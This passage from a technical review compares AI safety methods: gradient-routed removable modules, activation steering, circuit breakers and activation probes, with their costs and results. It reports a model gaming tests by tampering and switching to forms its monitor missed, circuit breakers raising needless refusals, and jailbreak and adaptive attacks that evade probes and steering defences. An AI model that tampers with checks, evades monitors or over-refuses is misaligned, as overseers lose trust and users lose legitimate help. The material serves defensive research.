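The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, and each module had 49.2 million parameters.

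GRAM roughly matched separately filtered models on all three measures, averaged over five access profiles (the core alone, or the core with one of the four modules). A simpler method also roughly matched them. It trains the core on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once. Its virology score held steady with all four modules active, whereas running all four adapters together made every score worse.

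GRAM also did better with missing labels. In a test on 400-million-parameter models, the team removed half the labels. GRAM let unlabelled text train every module, while filtering and LoRA had to treat it as ordinary text. The ratio on withheld subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. GRAM's core ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. If labels are as unreliable as the earlier filtering experiments suggest, GRAM's advantage with missing labels is a stronger reason to use it than its results with perfect labels.

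From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods became more effective at withholding subjects as models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on permitted virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients. Training even that model took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly an eightieth of the compute for Olmo 3 7B.

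### Five profiles from one training run

Let T be the cost of one pretraining run, n the number of access profiles, and p the extra training GRAM needs to make up for any loss in the core. Separate filtered models cost nT and GRAM costs (1 + p)T, so filtering costs n ÷ (1 + p) times as much:

| Profiles | No penalty | 6% penalty | 25% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
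| 5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 12.8 |

Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving because they gave GRAM the same compute as one ordinary training run. The core ratios of 0.94 and 0.96 suggest a penalty of around 5%. GRAM therefore takes slightly more compute than filtering for one profile, but less for two or more unless the penalty approaches 100%. Four modules allow sixteen combinations.

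The comparison overstates GRAM's savings, because a developer could extend copies of one filtered model, as O'Brien proposed, instead of training five from scratch. If each of four copies added 8%, the total would be 1.32T, compared with 1.06T for GRAM with a 6% penalty. GRAM would then save about 20%, rather than the 80% it saves over training five models from scratch. LoRA adapters took no more compute to train than GRAM in these experiments.

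Full copies also take up memory, even if few people use them. Five models need five times the parameters of one, while GRAM's four modules add about a quarter to the 800-million-parameter model. Modules don't reduce safety testing in the same way, because each profile behaves differently. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) restricted users differently within one set of weights, and found that restrictions that did little harm separately could damage fluency and permitted knowledge when combined.

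### Weak attackers and finished models

The attack on GRAM was mild. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each withheld subject, whereas EleutherAI used 305 million on its filtered models. They used the same amount for every model size, which was more than a fifth of the subject's training text for the smallest model but about 0.2% for the largest. Larger models therefore faced a relatively weaker attack, which explains some of their apparent gain in resistance. The researchers expect that retraining on more data would recover part of the removed knowledge. Removing a module also doesn't stop users from putting documents on the subject in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.

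Both methods require a new pretraining run. Jin and colleagues avoid this with REX, which works on finished mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. REX copies the experts whose use increases most when the model processes biology instead of general text. It then trains the originals on general text and trains the model to send biology text to the copies. It then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU. On Qwen3.5, this took 273 million tokens before the RMU stage. REX lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the general knowledge score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Much of the loss in general knowledge was in biology and health.

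After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model scored 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU. On another model, Intern-S2, REX's score rebounded to 55.0%. The team fine-tuned REX with the removable experts attached and deleted them afterwards, so the results show that a developer can post-train the full model without putting much biology back into the public version. They don't measure how well the public version resists fine-tuning by someone who downloads it, because that version has no removable experts to absorb the new training.

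Gradient routing may also help with misbehaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test. Their monitor recognised only one form of tampering. When they penalised the tampering it caught, the model switched to another form in about 26% of attempts. When they instead sent updates from flagged attempts to a removable add-on and deleted it after training, tampering of every kind fell almost to zero. With this method the monitor didn't affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to evade it.

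### Deciding who gets a module

On a hosted model, GRAM's protection is only as good as the provider's checks on its customers. Vanagas and colleagues point out that two users with different permissions can also pool their answers. For an open-weight model, the developer could publish the core and keep the modules private, but a single leaked module would restore the removed ability for everyone who had the core. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding parts of a model undermines the purpose of open release, and that distributing them securely becomes impractical as the number of access levels grows.

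Roland and colleagues don't estimate the cost of checking users. At about $31,000 for a run of EleutherAI's size, one GRAM run with a 6% penalty would cost roughly $122,000 less than five filtered runs. If vetting one user cost $50, about 2,400 checks would cancel that saving. Filtered models and classifier exemptions need the same checks, so the cost of vetting is no reason to prefer them to GRAM, but it can make any system of tiered access more expensive than expected from training costs alone.

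## Changing a model's internal activations

Steering works on a finished model without changing its weights. The provider adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, and can leave the vector out for the next request. A removable module can withhold only a subject that the developer set apart during training, whereas steering can also target behaviour, such as dishonesty, that isn't tied to one subject.

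### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave this line of research its name. To find a direction for honesty, they showed a chat model the same statements under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, and recorded its activations each time. The simplest way to get a direction from such recordings is to subtract the averages:

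d = (mean activation when honest) − (mean activation when dishonest)

What the individual statements are about largely cancels out, leaving whatever differs consistently between the two conditions. To steer, the developer picks a layer and replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. The researchers mostly used a variant that finds the main direction of variation among paired differences, but subtracting averages did best when they compared several methods. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

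A direction that detects a concept well may still be useless for steering. In the same comparison, logistic regression found the direction that best separated good outcomes from bad ones, but adding it to the activations barely changed what the model wrote.

The researchers tested honesty steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using two Llama 2 chat models:

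| Method | 7B model, % correct | 13B model, % correct | Extra computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 | – |
| Fixed vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | Almost none |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 | Over three times the inference compute |
| Trained adapter | 42.3 | 47.5 | Almost none |

The contrast vector did best because it is tailored to each question. The model processes each input again under an honest and a dishonest prompt, and the difference between the resulting activations becomes the vector. The adapter is a small set of added weights trained to reproduce that effect, so most of the extra computation happens once, during training, instead of at every use. Similar adapters trained against immoral and power-seeking behaviour lowered the 7B model's immorality score in a set of text-based games from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward hardly changed.

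### Where the cost lies

In a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, steering at one layer takes one multiplication and one addition per number, or 8,192 FLOPs per token. This is the same as a linear probe and about 0.00006% of the computation needed to generate the token. Steering at all 32 layers would add about 0.002%. By comparison, a 50-token instruction in the prompt adds about 10% to the computation for a 500-token answer, unless the provider stores the processed instruction and reuses it.

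Finding a direction takes little computation too. Running 128 pairs of 100-token examples through the model needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, roughly a second on an H100. Most of the work is in choosing the examples, the layer and the strength, and in testing for side effects. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths on ten instructions for each concept, which makes 140 answers to judge per concept at a single layer. A safety team would also have to test knowledge, reasoning and refusals at every promising setting.

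Steering strength is hard to set because stronger steering damages other abilities. In AxBench, models followed instructions steadily less well as strength increased, with every steering method the team used. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, for a vector representing "evil".

Steering can also weaken refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), models that had complied with 0% of harmful requests complied with 2% to 27% when steered in even a random direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that some directions increased the success of jailbreaks by up to 57%. A company that steers only for tone would therefore have to repeat its safety tests. Goyal and Daumé note in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that few evaluations check whether steering changes only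 the intended property.

### Prompting did better on AxBench

AxBench compares steering with prompting. Wu and colleagues tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The team also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

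| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference of averages was the best detector but steered poorly. Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the difference of averages stayed at about 0.24.

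Part of the gap comes from how researchers choose directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and label sparse autoencoder features and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result, which was well below prompting.

AxBench tests how well methods add a topic to a model's output for a cooperative user, whereas a safeguard usually has to suppress something the user is trying to get. The AxBench results therefore don't settle which method is best for safety. Users can argue with an instruction in the prompt but can't address a vector directly. Even so, a developer would want evidence that a vector works better than a well-written instruction before accepting the vector's side effects.

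### Persona vectors during use and during training

In 2025 researchers working with Anthropic applied the method to character traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts). They called the directions persona vectors and used them in two ways. Run-time steering subtracts the vector as the model generates text. Preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning builds less of it into the weights. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should show less of the trait, while running it takes no extra computation.

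Two of the researchers recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. They examined its side effects when training on harmless data in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) then tested whether it also preserved refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three open models on data that encouraged one of the traits, which raised its measured expression to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with steering vectors of increasing strength. The table gives the results at the highest strength. Attack success is the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, that got a harmful answer.

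| Model and trait | Trait expression after steering | Attack success, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

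MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series, so a developer watching only that score would have missed these changes. The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. The training data alone had apparently made refusals less common, and the vector may mostly have counteracted that. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the 14-billion-parameter model, one score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with another set of unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

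Run-time steering reduced both traits to below 6% on every model. It usually left the text coherent, but Llama's coherence fell to 40% when the team steered strongly against hallucination. The team applied run-time steering to the original models, which expressed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time before steering, so its much better figures aren't directly comparable with the preventative ones. The team also didn't measure MMLU under run-time steering, so the results can't confirm the original reason for preferring the preventative version.

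### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breaking makes a change to the activations permanent by training it into the weights. The method uses two losses. Let h₀ be the original model's activation vector and h the retrained model's vector for the same text:

- Rerouting loss, on harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀)).
- Retain loss, on ordinary text: ‖h − h₀‖.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the rerouting loss no longer has any effect. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start of training, but the two losses have equal weight by the end.

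The training changes only low-rank adapters. A full 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices that together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The developer can merge the product into the original weights afterwards, so the adapter adds no computation when the model runs.

In the first results, Zou and colleagues reduced the average success rate across direct requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. In a separate test where Llama could call software tools, harmful calls fell by about 84%.

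The ability scores understate the effect on ordinary users. On a sample of real conversations, Llama's rate of needless refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which would mean 40,000 more refusals per million similar requests. A small probe trained on the same text and set to refuse equally often came fairly close to matching the circuit breaker's protection.

Later tests were less favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) used a stronger test, which raised attack success from the reported 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral to 100% on both. The test assumes access to the weights, so it matters mainly for open-weight models, and ordinary chat models failed it too. In EleutherAI's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning also removed the protection.

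In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained circuit breakers on four other models and tested them against attacks that change only the text of the prompt. Attack success fell from 19.5% to 9.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 51.2% to 30.2% on Ministral 8B, but it didn't fall on Llama 2 7B or Qwen2 1.5B. The team was promoting a rival method and may have tuned circuit breaking less carefully, but the results suggest that circuit breaking doesn't transfer easily to a new model.

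### Steering only some of the tokens

A fixed vector alters every token, including those in harmless answers. Several 2026 methods are designed to intervene only when needed. *FineSteer* (2026), for example, first checks whether a request needs steering and, if so, builds a vector for that request.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use one of two gates to decide at each token whether to steer. The simpler gate measures how far the current activation already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that fall furthest short. The other also keeps a running average of recent shortfalls, so it steers more often when the text has been drifting for a while. Either gate adds about a millionth of the computation in a forward pass.

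On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gate with a memory kept 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering towards fear or sadness while steering about half the tokens. The test most relevant to safety steered Gemma away from toxic language while it followed ordinary instructions. Perplexity, a measure of fluency that is lower for more natural text, was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. With half the tokens steered, it was 30.2 with random selection and 23.9 with the memory gate. A judge model preferred fully steered answers to unsteered ones 43% of the time, and gated answers to unsteered ones 56% of the time.

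Tran and colleagues' own method, BarrierSteer, uses a small network that scores each activation vector. A score b(h) of zero or more counts as safe. When the score is negative, the method corrects the step from the previous token's activation to the current one. If Δ is that step and ∇b is the direction in which the score rises fastest, the corrected step for a single barrier is

u = Δ + max(0, −∇b·Δ − αb) × ∇b / ‖∇b‖²

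The added term is zero if the activations are already returning to the safe region fast enough. Otherwise, it is just large enough to make them do so. Combining 14 barriers, each trained on a different category of harm, cut Qwen2 1.5B's harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%.

The main test used harmful requests that were absent from training, with nine familiar kinds of attack and one adaptive attack designed to work against defended models. All figures are percentages, without and then with BarrierSteer:

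| Model | Familiar attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Needless refusals | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

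Qwen's mathematics score nearly halved, although the paper describes steering as preserving usefulness. The score fell about as far at a tenth of the strength and under three other steering methods, so part of the drop may come from how the team ran the steered models. Raising the steering strength, α, from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%, but it also raised needless refusals from 29% to 77% and lowered MMLU from 55.7% to 37.8%.

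BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrected, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method. In a service that generates 50 tokens a second, correcting every token would add about 12% to the waiting time. The mathematical guarantee covers only the learned score, so the method does nothing if the network wrongly scores a harmful state as safe.

### A bound on unnecessary interventions

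*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's activations but doesn't change them. A small network uses them to estimate V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe given the text so far. The model proposes a next token, and the method rejects it if V would fall below a threshold. If every candidate in a batch fails, the method picks the one with the highest V.

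The method's main attraction is a limit on how often it disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. Let p be the probability that the unsteered model answers a given prompt safely. The odds of an unsafe ending start at (1 − p)/p and change with each token. Among answers that end safely, these odds have no tendency to rise or fall on average. A non-negative quantity of this kind that starts at m has at most an m/L chance of ever reaching a level L. Since V falls below c exactly when the odds exceed (1 − c)/c,

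chance of disturbing a safe answer ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

If p is 0.9 and c is 0.3, the limit is 0.43 × 0.11, or about 4.8%. If c is 0.5 instead, the limit is 11%. For a mixture of prompts, the second factor becomes an average over the prompts with safe answers.

The formula assumes that V is exact, but V comes from a trained network and may not be. The researchers therefore set c using a separate collection of safe answers, so that the rate of unnecessary interventions stays below a chosen target. In their tests, the measured rate followed the target closely.

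They worked with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 4 model on three public collections of prompts. One comparison was with controlled decoding, which makes safer tokens more likely without banning any:

| Prompts | Harmless answers, unsteered | Controlled decoding | Value filtering | Target for unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
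| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

These gains came under a loose limit, shown in the last column, which let the filter alter between 45% and 85% of answers that were already safe. Replacing one token may change an answer little, though. Across the full experiments, the filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than those of rival methods, with similar or better helpfulness for a given level of safety. Controlled decoding ran at its mildest setting here, so the table doesn't show its best performance. The same Llama model labelled the training data for safety and judged the final answers, which may inflate the results of every method that used the value network.

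Value filtering can take much more compute than adding a vector. The network needs activations for each candidate token, so each rejected candidate adds roughly one forward pass.

### Steering outside the laboratory

Public accounts of companies steering their models mostly describe experiments and demonstrations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how researchers amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. The researchers then tested, in a case study, whether similar features could reduce social bias.

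The financial technology company Ramp built Steer, a public playground where people can try activation steering on a language model. Steer is meant to help people understand models, not to protect users, though ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* calls it "production-ready". Much of the engineering dealt with ordinary problems of running a service, such as cutting the time to start an idle server from 60–120 seconds to 5–12 seconds. A provider could steer a commercial model without customers being able to tell, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that no provider does.

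## Reading activations with probes in Gemini

Companies have said more about reading activations than about steering them. Google runs probes in public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind the probes. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

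### Why a probe takes so little computation

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already computed the vector, so this arithmetic is the only extra computation, whereas a separate classifier has to process the text from scratch.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the two for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe that reads L layers with d numbers in each needs 2Ld operations per token:

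- Linear probe on every layer: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 FLOPs.
- Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters: 2 × (4 × 10⁹) = 8 billion FLOPs.

In the example, the probe needs about 1/21,000 of the classifier's computation, but the example seems to use the wrong dimensions for the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives this model 62 layers with 5,376 numbers in each. With those dimensions, the probe needs 667,000 FLOPs, or about 1/12,000 of the classifier's computation. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Gemma itself needs about 54 billion FLOPs per token. The probe adds about 0.001% to that, and the classifier adds 15%.

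Gemini's probes read fewer activations but do more computation on each. They read one layer, halfway through the model, and pass each token's vector through a two-layer network 100 units wide. Google doesn't publish Gemini's dimensions, but on a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 numbers per vector, this would take about 840,000 FLOPs per token. A monitor as large as that model would need 17,000 times as many, which fits the study's claim of a more than 10,000-fold saving over language-model classifiers.

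### Attacks hidden in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to flag prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes did not read the model's answers. The training mixture held 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The test sets deliberately differed from the training mixture. Some held jailbreaks or requests another model had rewritten to disguise them. Others buried a request in ordinary computer code, in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

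A probe has to combine its scores for individual tokens into one classification of the prompt. The simplest method averages them. If 100 tokens are harmful, they supply a tenth of the scores being averaged in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1/9,000 of them in a 900,000-token prompt.

An attention probe uses a weighted average in which a token's weight is proportional to exp(q·y), where y is the token's processed activation vector and q is a learned vector. For those 100 tokens to carry half the total weight in the short prompt, each needs nine times the weight of a harmless token, so its q·y must be higher by ln 9, or 2.2. In the long prompt, each needs 9,000 times the weight, which requires a gap of 9.1 in q·y. Training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward a gap that large.

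The team's MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each vₕ is a learned scorer. The probe takes the highest score that each scorer gives to any token j, then adds these scores together. Extra harmless text can't lower a maximum, but each added token is another chance for a false alarm. If every harmless token had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of causing one, false alarms would occur on 0.01% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 8.6% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

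The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest result. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and prevents distant text from diluting the score. The team chose this design for its further experiments.

All figures are percentages:

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, disguised attacks | Weighted error |
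|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
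| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The weighted error also covers jailbreaks and harmless security questions, and it penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. On long inputs, attention probes raised no false alarms but missed 88% of attacks, although the paper says at one point that they flag too much. MultiMax does flag too much on long inputs, and a version with twice as many scorers flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

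Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to load them in pieces. A developer might accept that cost for a single probe, but it is a serious obstacle when searching through many designs. The team ran such a search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at something like MultiMax by itself. The final design's weighted error was 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the rolling-window probe's.

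Whether the probes or the language models did better depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the rolling-window probe design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Flash missed fewer multi-turn and disguised attacks, but it wrongly flagged 14.1% of short harmless security questions, while the probe flagged 6.7%. A company with many customers in computer security might therefore prefer the probe even if both cost the same.

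### The cost of passing on doubtful cases

A provider can also combine the two in a cascade. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade clears prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share p of requests goes on to the second. For N requests the total is Nc₁ + pNc₂, so

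average cost per request = c₁ + p·c₂

The cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on everything as long as c₁ is less than (1 − p)c₂. In one of Anthropic's earlier cascades, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second stage's compute. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's newer system puts a probe first and, for the cases it passes on, combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

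With a probe in front, c₁ almost disappears. If it is 1/10,000 of c₂, the formula gives:

| Share passed on | Cost relative to the language model alone |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0801, or about 1/12 |
| 3% | 0.0301, or about 1/33 |
| 2% | 0.0201, or about 1/50 |

The Gemini study reports that its most accurate cascade defers 8% of prompts to Flash, but an appendix gives the share as about 3% at the same setting. The study also reports that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost.

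The 1/50 figure may describe a cheaper setting, since a cascade can beat Flash without reaching its own lowest possible error. Prompt length could also explain the gap. The formula assumes that all requests cost the same, but a language model costs more to run on longer prompts. If the deferred 8% of prompts were a quarter of the average length, they would contain only 2% of the tokens. That is plausible in a test that mixes short questions with prompts near a million tokens. Under any of these explanations, the cascade costs less than a tenth as much as Flash alone.

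The most accurate cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually raised the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong.

### When the first stage is less accurate

The saving shrinks quickly if the probe is unsure about a large share of traffic. McKenzie and colleagues built probes that monitor Llama 3.3 70B for "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Medical advice can be high-stakes without being misuse. The team trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on other datasets, including clinical notes and posts about mental health.

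Averaged over the test sets, a probe scored a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. This was about as good as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. But with false positives held to 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. The team concluded that neither should be relied on alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

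They suggest running the probe at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% and sending flagged cases for a second check. Since most traffic is harmless, p would then be at least about 0.2 to 0.4, and the cascade would use about that fraction of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. In one of their experiments, sending the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain to an 8-billion-parameter classifier worked as well as running that classifier on everything, and reduced compute 2.5-fold. The probe already uses only a millionth of the classifier's compute, so making it more accurate would save far more than reducing its own compute.

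A probe can also be valued by the cost of the separate classifier it could replace. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Such a classifier would add about 2% to the cost of running the model, so using the probe instead saves about that much. Retraining the model's last layer as a detector worked much better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

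### Unfamiliar inputs and determined attackers

Probes can rely too heavily on single words. One of McKenzie and colleagues' probes rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". It also wrongly rated a request about "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. Adding labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run helps a good deal. Thirty-two conversations were enough to improve performance, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model.

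The Gemini probes were also weakest against kinds of attack that were rare or absent in training. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. After they used AlphaEvolve to improve an automated attacker, the attacker's success rate on a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%.

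Giving that attacker feedback on its failures worked no better than letting it start afresh, but starting afresh is easy. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 78% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but a provider still can't rely on the probe alone. A cascade doesn't help with an attack that the probe confidently clears, because the language model never checks it.

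### A new probe for every model

Only someone who can read a model's activations can run a probe on it. A business that rents a model over the internet normally can't, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the probe out. A new model also needs a new probe, because its activations represent text differently.

Retraining a probe for a new model takes little compute. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours of training on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, once they had stored the activations. Their whole project, including failed experiments, used about $7,000 of computing. A developer can reuse old labelled conversations by running them through the new model.

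Such access might make monitors more accurate as well as more efficient, if activations reveal things that the text does not. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in outside material. Some monitors used the original activations, and others used activations from the same model rereading the conversation in a different wording or format. Monitors using the original activations scored consistently higher, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

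If the same is true of misuse, the main advantage of probes is their lower cost, since a provider could get nearly the same accuracy by paying to process the text again. The experiment used models that answered in one token without written reasoning, and its monitors were much larger than ordinary probes. The benefit was also bigger where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour.

### Measured on a working server

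Google has published no running costs for its production probes, but the company Reflection AI has measured them for its own probe on a test server. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a probe to Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and a small memory that it updates at every token, so it can follow a long session in which Beam uses tools.

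By the usual rule for counting FLOPs, the probe adds 0.0015% to the computation per token. But with 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, it reduced output by 4.8%, a percentage about 3,000 times as large, and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The FLOP count leaves out the time the server spends scheduling the probe's work and holding back each token until its score arrives.

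Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary. But output per processor then falls by about 20%, because five processors do slightly less work than four did without the probe. Using a separate processor makes sense only if it can run the probe for several copies of the model.

The probe was accurate, at least on data like its training set. With the threshold set to flag no more than 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where in a session the harm occurred. When the researchers lowered the limit on flagged harmless sessions to 1%, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages.

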